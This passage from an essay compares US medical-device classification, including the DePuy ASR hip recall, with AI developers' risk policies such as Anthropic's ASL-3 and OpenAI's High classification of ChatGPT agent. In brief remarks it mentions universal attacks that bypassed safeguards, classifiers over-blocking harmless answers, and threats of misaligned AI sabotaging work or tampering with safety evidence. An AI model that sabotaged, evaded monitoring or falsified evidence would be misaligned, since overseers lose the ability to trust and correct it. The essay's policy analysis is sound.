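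Devices with premarket approval can also drift from their original design, because makers may change them through supplements to the original application. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, followed 373 such devices and found nearly 10,800 supplements. Only 1.2% were the type that requires clinical data. Two brands of defibrillator lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart, reached the market as supplements to products from the mid-1990s. Surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of people before they were recalled in 2007 and 2011, and investigators linked them to multiple deaths.

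In the same study, each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The supplements may not have caused the higher risk, since heavy use of a device could lead to both more changes and more recalls.

### The DePuy ASR hip

In a conventional hip replacement, a metal ball turns in a plastic-lined cup. The plastic wears away, so younger and more active patients often need a second operation. Surgeons and manufacturers hoped that a metal ball in a metal cup would last longer. If both surfaces are smooth enough, a film of fluid keeps them apart and they hardly wear.

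DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, designed the ASR (articular surface replacement) to compete with a successful metal-on-metal implant, the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing. The ASR came in two versions. The resurfacing implant caps the top of the thigh bone and preserves most of the bone, while the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, has a stem that goes down into the bone.

The two versions took different routes in the US. Resurfacing was a new technique there, so the FDA required a clinical study. Cohen reports that 4.9% of patients in the ASR group broke the neck of the thigh bone within two years, although experienced surgeons should see no more than 1% a year. DePuy withdrew its application, and the FDA never approved the resurfacing version.

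The total hip belonged to one of the old Class III types that could still use 510(k) clearance. In its 2005 application, DePuy claimed equivalence to three earlier products in design, materials and intended use. The company extended the range twice in 2008, as shown in the FDA files reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* and *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*.

| Clearance | What was new | What DePuy compared it with |
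|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | One-piece metal cup, 44 to 62 mm across | DePuy's Pinnacle metal liners, Wright Medical's Transcend hip, DePuy's Ultima heads and sleeves |
| January 2008 | Three spikes on the outside of the cup | The 2005 ASR cup |
| July 2008 | Larger cups, 64 to 70 mm across | Both earlier ASR cups and five other products |

DePuy submitted no clinical data for the July 2008 clearance and described the change as simply adding cup sizes. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the older designs had gone out of use because they performed badly.

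The ASR seems to have failed because of the shape of its cup. Derek McMinn, who designed the Birmingham implant, warned at a debate in 2005 that the cup was too shallow and would wear faster. Three years later David Langton, a surgical researcher in the north of England, reported that the edge of the cup was rubbing against the ball. Metal debris from the joint destroyed the muscle and other soft tissue around it, and cobalt and chromium entered some patients' blood. A somewhat shallower cup can look like a minor difference in a comparison of designs and materials.

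Surgeons measure failure by the revision rate, the share of implants that need another operation. A common benchmark is about 1% a year. In 2007 Australia's joint registry reported that 5.2% of ASR implants had needed revision within two years. The registry for England and Wales reported a rate of 13% after five years for the ASR total hip, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. In 2011 the British Orthopaedic Association cited higher rates for the total hip, from 21% at four years to 49% at six. In China, Jin, Ran and colleagues (2019), in *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, found that surgeons had revised 18 of 74 hips after an average of just over seven years.

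DePuy blamed the failures on how surgeons positioned the cup. The Australian registry found that surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. It warned the company and Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia at the end of 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after selling more than 93,000. Wienroth and colleagues report that Johnson & Johnson offered about 8,000 US claimants an estimated $2.47 billion in 2013, without accepting that the hip was defective. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists device design as the cause.

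The clinical study of the version that never reached the US market does not prove that a trial of the total hip, which faced no such study and went on to fail, would have exposed the wear. The study found broken bone necks, which a total hip cannot cause because the surgeon removes the neck. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that a trial might have identified the high revision rate, which was visible in the Australian registry after nine months.

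Britain's device regulator has argued that such trials may be too small and too short. A sample-size calculation partly supports this. If 5% of ASR patients and 2% of others needed revision within two years, a trial would need nearly 600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Blood tests could have given a warning with far fewer patients. In 2007 one of DePuy's own engineers presented two-year data in which 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood. A regulator might not have acted on that, since a year earlier a British advisory group had described the risk from metal debris as theoretical.

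DePuy had an interest in telling regulators that the implant was familiar and surgeons that it was new. One surgeon told Cohen that the company had promised the ASR would last considerably longer than the Birmingham. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* describes the same mismatch across metal-on-metal hips, which companies often got approved as equivalent while marketing them as innovations. A regulator could reasonably treat a claim of innovation as a reason to doubt the equivalence.

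### Whether device class predicts failure

If regulators classify devices well, devices in higher classes should fail more seriously or more often. Dubin and colleagues counted recalls through the end of 2019 for 28,556 devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. They compared the two routes to market, which mostly correspond to Class II and Class III devices. Recalls are also classified, but in the opposite order, so a Class I recall is the most serious and means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

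| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval were 7.3 times as likely as devices cleared through 510(k) to have a first Class I recall at any given time. Yet 216 of the 232 devices with Class I recalls, or 93%, had come through 510(k), because there were 91 times as many cleared devices as approved ones. A group with about a seventh of the recall rate but 91 times as many devices will have about 13 times as many recalls.

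Earlier researchers had reported that 510(k) devices were between twice and almost 12 times as likely to be recalled as devices with premarket approval. Most had started from a list of recalls, on which the more common kind of device was bound to dominate. Some had counted several recalls of one device separately, or ignored how long each device had been on sale. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some had also counted every supplement as a new device, which would add thousands to the total and make the recall rate look very low. One team reported nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval in nine years, with a 0.45% chance of a Class I recall, whereas Dubin and colleagues found 310 devices in ten years.

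The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) summarises a study of 157 heart devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, 71% of which had come through 510(k). That figure can easily mislead, because 97% of all heart devices in Dubin and colleagues' data had come through 510(k). Only 1.8% of the cleared heart devices had a Class I recall, compared with 9.6% of those with premarket approval.

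In the heart study, researchers could confirm testing in patients before sale for only 30 of the 157 recalled devices (19%). According to MedTech Dive, seven of the 30 had 510(k) clearance and 23 had premarket approval or an approved supplement. That is 6% of the cleared devices and about half of the others, so even the stricter route did not guarantee that a device had been tested in patients. The study covers only recalled devices, so it cannot show whether testing prevents recalls.

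Device class predicts serious recalls, at least on average. Many Class III devices keep people alive, so a fault in one is more likely to be dangerous enough for a Class I recall. Their makers also more often have to study them after sale, which reveals more faults. The higher rate of serious recalls therefore does not mean that premarket approval makes devices worse.

The most encouraging figure for those who favour comparison is that only about 1% of cleared devices had a Class I recall within nine years. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the 1% excludes the ASR, whose recall the FDA rated as Class II, and harmful devices that some companies withdrew without any recall. These figures also do not show how many cleared devices belonged in a higher class. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes, and few such pairs exist.

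### Recalled predicates and attempts at reform

A predicate's record is the best reason to trust it, but 510(k) clearance does not require that record to be good. A maker can cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, as long as the FDA did not order it off the market and no court found it adulterated or misbranded.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4) compared with devices descended from similar predicates without such recalls.

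This result supports judging a device by its relatives, because it suggests that related devices tend to share faults. The weakness of 510(k) is that reviewers compare the designs and can disregard how the older one performed. Banning recalled predicates would not be enough. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the newer device. To catch the rest, the FDA would have to re-examine a device's descendants whenever that device is recalled.

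The size of the effect depends on which recalls researchers count. FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say* describes a companion study of 35,176 devices, in which Everhart and colleagues found that citing predicates with ongoing recalls was associated with only a 14% higher relative risk. They included Class II recalls, which are far more common and often less serious.

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, had already recommended phasing out 510(k). It argued that comparing a new device to an older one cannot establish that the new one is safe and effective if nobody established that for the older one, and it wanted a new system with better evidence before and after sale. The FDA replied that it was open to improvements but did not think the process should end. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, objected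 that the Institute would replace a working system with an untried and unspecified one.

Companies also argue that stricter review would keep better technology from patients. Cohen doubts this for hip implants, where there was already plenty of choice. Australia's registry listed more than 1,500 combinations of stem and cup in 2010, but surgeons commonly used only 72. The companies' argument is stronger for devices with few alternatives.

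Congress kept 510(k), and the FDA has changed it piecemeal. In 2016 the agency began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and its product database now lists that requirement for the type with a cemented cup. In 2019 the agency began letting makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate. This helps against drift because the criteria stay the same as the devices change. In 2023 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance advising makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, believes that closing the loophole would take an act of Congress.

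### Small steps between AI models

AI developers also use older models to decide how much analysis a new one needs. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. A similar rule covers models Anthropic uses only internally.

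Much the same reasoning applies to AI models as to the catheter with stronger glue. If a model is barely more capable than one Anthropic has already analysed, a new analysis would probably repeat the old one and take time away from more important work.

A series of small improvements could weaken the rule if each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose that a 30% gain on some agreed measure counts as significant, and that each release gains 10% over the previous one. The third release would be more than 30% better than the model in the last Risk Report, so it would count as significant by that comparison. But no release would ever count as significant compared with the previous one, even though the eighth would be more than twice as capable as the model in the report.

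Anthropic's wording allows either outcome. If it released several models without analysing them publicly, it would compare each one with the last model it had analysed, and the gains would add up until they triggered the rule. But an analysis in a system card, the document that developers publish with a new model, also counts. If every release has a system card that covers these risks, Anthropic would compare each model only with the one before it. Each model would still get some analysis, but a large total gain over several releases might never trigger a separate analysis.

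Each regular report covers every model on public release, however small the latest step, so a chain of comparisons can run for only about six months before Anthropic has to review the whole chain. The ASR's chain ran for more than fifty years. Six months can still be a long time in AI, though, and the policy does not specify how large a gain must be to count as significant.

Anthropic's 2024 policy guarded better against small changes adding up. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Three releases that each raised effective compute by 60% would together have triggered an assessment. Anthropic could get the same protection under the current policy by comparing each new model with the last model covered by a full Risk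 Report, just as the FDA could compare each new hip implant with its most recent ancestor tested in patients.

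## Assuming the higher class until a lower one is shown

Some new products have no known failure rates and do not closely resemble any product with a track record. A regime can still classify such a product by starting it in a high class and moving it down only when someone shows that a lower class is enough.

The main argument for this rule is that it gives the maker a reason to find out how risky its product is. The maker is usually best placed to do the studies because it has the design, the prototypes and the engineers. If new products start in a low class, the maker can already sell, so a study can only hurt it. If they start in a high class, a maker who believes its product is safe gains by proving it, and one who expects a study to go badly gains nothing by staying quiet.

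The rule also avoids a weakness of risk estimates, which, without failure data, depend mostly on how unsure engineers say they are. It places a product in the high class because the risk is unknown, and the product can be reclassified once the risk is known. If the default is wrong, the product has usually been over-classified, which is easier to detect than under-classification. Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on how much worse under-classification would be.

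### How a default differs from a ban

A product assumed to be in the higher class can still be released. A maker can sell a Class III device once it has shown that the device is safe and effective, and an AI developer can release a model it presumes to be dangerous if it adds the safeguards for that class. The rule determines how much evidence is required before a product gets lighter treatment, and who has to supply it.

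Assuming the higher class can stop a project if nobody can meet that class's demands. OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a High model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and it committed to halting development of any such model until it had. Presuming that a model is Critical would therefore stop the project, rather than just add the work required for a High model. Anyone who favours this rule has to decide which level to presume.

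### Automatic Class III and the De Novo route

In the US, new medical devices start in Class III whatever their risk. Most move to a lower class at once because their makers find a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Without another route to a lower class, the maker of a harmless device with no predicate would need the same kind of approval as the maker of a pacemaker.

Congress created this route to a lower class, the De Novo classification request, in 1997, according to the FDA's *Reclassification* page. At first, a maker had to apply for 510(k) clearance and wait for the FDA to reject the comparison before it could ask for a lower class. Since July 2012, makers have been able to apply directly. One aim of the current regulation, the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), is to save the agency and companies money on premarket approval for devices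 that do not need it.

According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page, the maker must propose Class I or Class II and argue that the controls for that class give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. General controls are the basic rules for devices of every class. Special controls apply to one type of device and might include a particular performance test or a label warning. The maker supports the argument with laboratory data, clinical data where relevant, and a comparison of the likely benefits and risks.

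The FDA generally declines a request if the controls would not be enough, if the benefits do not outweigh the risks, or if the data are insufficient to judge either. The maker therefore bears the burden of proof, since a device without enough data stays in Class III. After a refusal, the maker can apply for premarket approval, or collect more data and submit a new request.

The table compares the three main routes. The consultancy Emergo by UL got the counts from a search of FDA records and describes them as approximate. The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these fees.

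| Route | Typical use | Authorized in 2025 | Standard fee, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device has a predicate | 3,238 | $28,653 |
| De Novo request | There is no predicate, and the maker argues for Class I or II | 27 | $191,020 |
| Premarket approval | The device stays in Class III | 41 | $636,732 |

The FDA aims to decide a De Novo request in 150 review days. The clock stops when the agency asks for more information, and the maker has up to 180 days to supply it, so a request that meets the goal can still take 330 days. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* notes that the current goal covers 70% of requests and that the next fee agreement would raise this to 90%. The fee is probably a small part of the cost for a device that needs a clinical study.

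About 98% of the devices in the table came through 510(k). The rule is strict, but in practice it affects only the few devices whose makers cannot find a predicate. The US system's caution therefore depends largely on how readily the FDA accepts that a new device is similar to its predicate.

### The EU's presumption for large AI models

The EU's AI Act has a similar default for general-purpose AI models, based on training compute instead of novelty. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will.

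When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risks. A plausible candidate would be a model whose developer used a lot of computing power on an inefficient method, leaving it weaker than rivals below the threshold. If the Commission does not find the argument well enough supported, the model keeps its classification and the provider still has the extra duties. The argument is difficult to make because a provider that can foresee crossing the threshold may have to notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test.

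The Act is precautionary only about large models. Below the compute threshold, the burden is on the Commission to place a model in the higher class. For example, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train stays out of the class unless the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A model that takes 22% more, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, is in the class unless its provider successfully argues that it should be excluded.

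### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Two AI developers applied the same principle to themselves in 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach this threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having reached it.

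Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied this approach. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to be sufficient, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start learning how to run them.

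That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not determined that it was.

As a result, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a file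 as large as the model.

The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic reserved the right to go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also had to check whether the model needed ASL-4, and concluded that it did not. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards, so assuming that the model needed them would have been much closer to a ban.

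### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it met the definition, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). High means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product classified as High.

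OpenAI did this because it believed that recent gains, though each looked minor, could together take a model across the threshold. Its earlier models were already close, and the agent was somewhat better.

The test results were mixed. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly. The earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people who have laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

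OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents. Scores with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and 36.9%, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% without it. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect and found none, which is weak evidence that the model belonged in a lower class. Participants used a version of the finished product, and OpenAI counted the exercise as a test of its safeguards, so the scores do not measure how much the model could help without those safeguards.

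After the decision, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, usable instructions on biology that could be used for good or harm. One automated system picks out conversations about biology, and a second decides whether each answer is safe to show. People who try to use the agent to make a weapon can lose their accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. In testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that could bypass these safeguards, and OpenAI patched all seven.

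The safeguards also block some harmless answers to ordinary users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second system caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but it should have let through about 35% of what it flagged. OpenAI accepted these errors because it preferred them to missing dangerous answers.

### Safety margins

A developer can also leave a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the point where it acts and the point where it thinks danger begins, because tests can miss things. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better prompts or tools. It therefore starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

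Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a numerical margin. The company tested models each time effective compute rose fourfold, and the tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger point. The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests because a model that only just passed could grow fourfold before its next test. It would then still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger point.

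In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the figure. According to the change log in its 2026 policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to specify precisely how large a buffer should be. There was good reason for doubt, because effective compute measures improvements in training, but better tools or prompts can also make a finished model more capable, and Anthropic had no way to convert those gains into compute. Those gains could shrink a sixfold gap in compute without any further training.

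The process engineers described earlier could calculate a margin from how far off their estimates were likely to be. Nobody had comparable data on how far tests understate an AI model's abilities, so the factor of six was a judgement, even though it looked exact.

In place of the number, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The Anthropic policy in force in May 2025 set out what this had to include:

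- an account of the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, with a compelling case that no other serious one was missing;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- a serious attempt to draw out those skills, using a version without safety training and the resources a realistic attacker would have;
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

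This covers more sources of error than a buffer in compute, including the possibility that testers did not try hard enough, but it is harder to enforce. An outsider with the figures could check whether a model was within a factor of six of a line, whereas the people who approve the case decide what counts as "sufficiently far". A developer could get some of the benefits of both by publishing a rough figure with its reasons and revising it as evidence comes in.

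### Do makers avoid or disguise novelty?

A rule that penalises novelty may lead companies to avoid it. The fee for a De Novo request is nearly seven times the fee for a 510(k) application. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones, so a competitor can file a 510(k) application comparing its own device with the first, for a fee of $28,653. Because the first company pays to establish the lower class and the rest of the market benefits, a company might reasonably wait for another to go first.

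It might also describe a new product as an old one, as DePuy did with its hip implant. The 3,238 clearances and 27 De Novo authorizations are consistent with this being common, but they don't prove it, because most new devices probably are small changes to old ones.

Supporters can reply that it should be cheaper to move a device out of the high class, and the 2012 amendment was a step towards that. The FDA could also cut the De Novo fee or let the first company recover some of the cost from companies that later rely on its device. Neither change would do much to stop companies from presenting new devices as more similar to existing ones than they are, which benefits them as long as reviewers accept weak comparisons. Reviewers can only prevent this by examining claims of similarity more strictly.

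Training compute is easier to check than novelty, so the EU's presumption is less open to this kind of argument. A provider can still stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations and improve the model in ways that use little compute.

### When nobody can rule anything out

No series of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, because somebody may later find a way to bring it out. If any remaining doubt means that an ability "cannot be ruled out", every capable model belongs in the higher class, whatever its test results. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that there could be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. After putting ChatGPT agent in the High class without definitive evidence, OpenAI did the same with its next major model, gpt-5-thinking, in almost the same words.

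The rule needs a standard of proof short of certainty, and existing regimes have one. The FDA asks for reasonable assurance, and makers of 27 novel devices provided it in 2025. Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways to improve it. That standard separated Claude Sonnet 4 from Claude Opus 4, which came out at the same time. Sonnet 4 showed smaller gains that did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

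This reply is weaker for AI. A hip implant stays the same while its maker collects evidence, but each generation of AI models tends to be more capable than the last, so the case for a lower class gets weaker every few months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove its ASL-3 protections. By July 2026, its policy had otherwise moved away from fixed safety levels, but the company planned to maintain or improve those protections for any model that could significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The presumption is likely to be permanent in practice, at least for the most capable models.

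### A crowded top class

If every product is in the top class, reviewers can no longer use the class to decide where to look first. Full review of every medical device would overwhelm the FDA. But AI developers can reuse safeguards across models, whereas a clinical trial of one implant does not reduce the work for later ones. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built, so the tenth model in the class takes much less work than the first.

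The AI classes are also narrow. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers do not interfere with most conversations. A class that contains every leading model can still be useful if it imposes only the safeguards for one kind of harm. To identify which of those models need the closest scrutiny, developers need a higher level with its own threshold and safeguards.

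Developers may also be tempted to relax a class's requirements when many systems fall into it. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but the change made the requirements easier to meet just as the company was about to apply them. Assuming the higher class is a weaker precaution if the developer can reduce its requirements at the same time.

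The two AI decisions also changed what the companies had to prove. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision. But a developer that can tolerate the higher class has less reason to find out whether its model belongs there. The maker of a Class III device wants data that would move it to a lower class, while an AI developer with its safeguards already running can keep releasing models without learning whether they need them.

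## Arguing each case instead of using fixed levels

Assigning a system to a high safety level protects people only if someone has worked out what developers must do at that level. In 2025 OpenAI had no safeguards ready for its Critical level, and Anthropic had not defined ASL-4. Supporters of safety cases see such gaps as a sign that fixed levels are suited to a different kind of problem. They want each developer to argue instead, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use.

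Fixed levels work well for hazards that engineers already understand. People who write lift standards know that cables fray and brakes wear, so they can list the right tests in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a hazard they have never seen. If a hospital applied its trolley rules to its first delivery robot, the robot might pass every check on its wheels and brakes and still drive into a patient.

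A level set too early can also be too strict. Anthropic's first policy automatically required stronger protection (ASL-3) for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help, past a set threshold. By October 2024, Anthropic understood the threats better and decided that these abilities did not call for ASL-3 at that threshold. From then on, a model that reached it would prompt only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them.

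### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers now write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings too.

For the hospital robot, the claim might be that it will not seriously injure anyone in the corridors. The argument might be that a collision causes serious injury only above a certain speed, and that a separate limiter keeps the robot below that speed even if its navigation software fails. The evidence would include measurements of impact force and tests in which engineers made the software fail and recorded the robot's speed.

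A reviewer can challenge each part of the argument. The engineers may have measured impacts on a dummy with the build of a healthy adult, although many patients are frail. They may have tested the limiter only on level floors. The argument also does not cover a patient who trips over a robot that has stopped. The hospital would need either another argument about tripping or a narrower claim, such as one limited to corridors that patients do not use.

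A safety case can easily leave out the argument connecting its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of an AI safety case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test resembles real attacks and the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. A reviewer may not notice those assumptions unless the developer writes them down.

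*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three main arguments that AI developers can make: that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI switched to the safeguards argument with ChatGPT agent.

The strength of a case depends on how its parts combine. If a conclusion needs six independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, there is only a 74% chance that all six hold. Independent backups make a case stronger. Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks together let through only 1% if they fail independently. But if both rely on the same list of dangerous topics, an attack on a topic missing from the list can get past both.

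### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, so someone has to decide how safe that is. British safety regulation uses the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The test deliberately favours safety by requiring a company to take a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth, which the company could refuse under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

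The principle does not fix how large the disproportion must be, and there is a good case for demanding more when more lives are at stake. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000 a year for 20 years. A regulator values preventing one death at £2 million. It expects companies to spend up to twice the benefit if the accident would kill one person, and up to ten times the benefit if it would kill 100. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

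| | Accident kills 1 person | Accident kills 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented in 20 years | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| Value of preventing them | £36,000 | £3.6 million |
| Multiple the regulator expects | 2 | 10 |
| The company must take the precaution if it costs up to | £72,000 | £36 million |

The second accident is 100 times as deadly, but the company has to spend up to 500 times as much to prevent it.

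Uncertainty about an accident's frequency can change whether a precaution is required. Suppose the larger accident might be ten times as frequent as the company thinks. The limit would then be £360 million, so a precaution costing £50 million would be optional on the best estimate but compulsory on the pessimistic one. A cautious regulator would use the pessimistic figure until the company showed it was wrong. Like presuming the higher class, this gives the company a reason to collect data, but the dispute is about one precaution and its price rather than a whole class of requirements.

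The calculation doesn't work for the largest risks. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of AI causing human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. It can do so only if someone gives extinction a finite value. If the loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to even the smallest reduction in risk, so a developer could never stop adding precautions. For such risks, the useful part of ALARP is asking what is practicable. A reviewer can find out whether another company already uses a safeguard and how long it would take to add.

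### Anthropic's change of February 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped setting out what future safety levels would require. It did not think it could specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. By July the policy described a fixed list of controls for future capabilities as "overly rigid". Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about each of four threats.

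| Threat | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| People with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Well-resourced groups develop new chemical or biological weapons | The same, for groups with far more money and expertise |
| Misaligned AI systems commit sabotage | The systems will not make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely |
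| AI automates research in fields such as weapons or AI itself | Neither leading states nor the developer's own staff can use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

The depth of assurance still depends on the risk. While sabotage is "merely plausible", a developer may need only a simple argument that its models lack the necessary skills. Once the risk is harder to rule out, Anthropic expects a combination of measures and evidence. The developer might restrict what its models can reach, review their code, monitor them, and test whether they could commit sabotage unnoticed. It would also look for evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. When AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer has to consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

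Arguing each case allows assurance to deepen gradually instead of in the steps that fixed levels impose. On the risk graph for the flammable-liquid vessel, a twenty-first operator was enough to raise the requirement by a whole safety integrity level. With a case-by-case argument, a developer whose model becomes slightly better at sabotage can add slightly more monitoring and explain why that is enough.

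Anthropic still uses some fixed rules. It keeps its ASL-3 protections, a fairly specific set of controls, for the familiar danger of novices making known weapons. For the new-weapons threat, it suggests security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A developer still needs a threshold to know when it has to argue its case, and those thresholds have been hard to write as well. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

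### From commitments to plans

In the same rewrite, Anthropic also separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its previous policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and to not training or releasing models without adequate safeguards.

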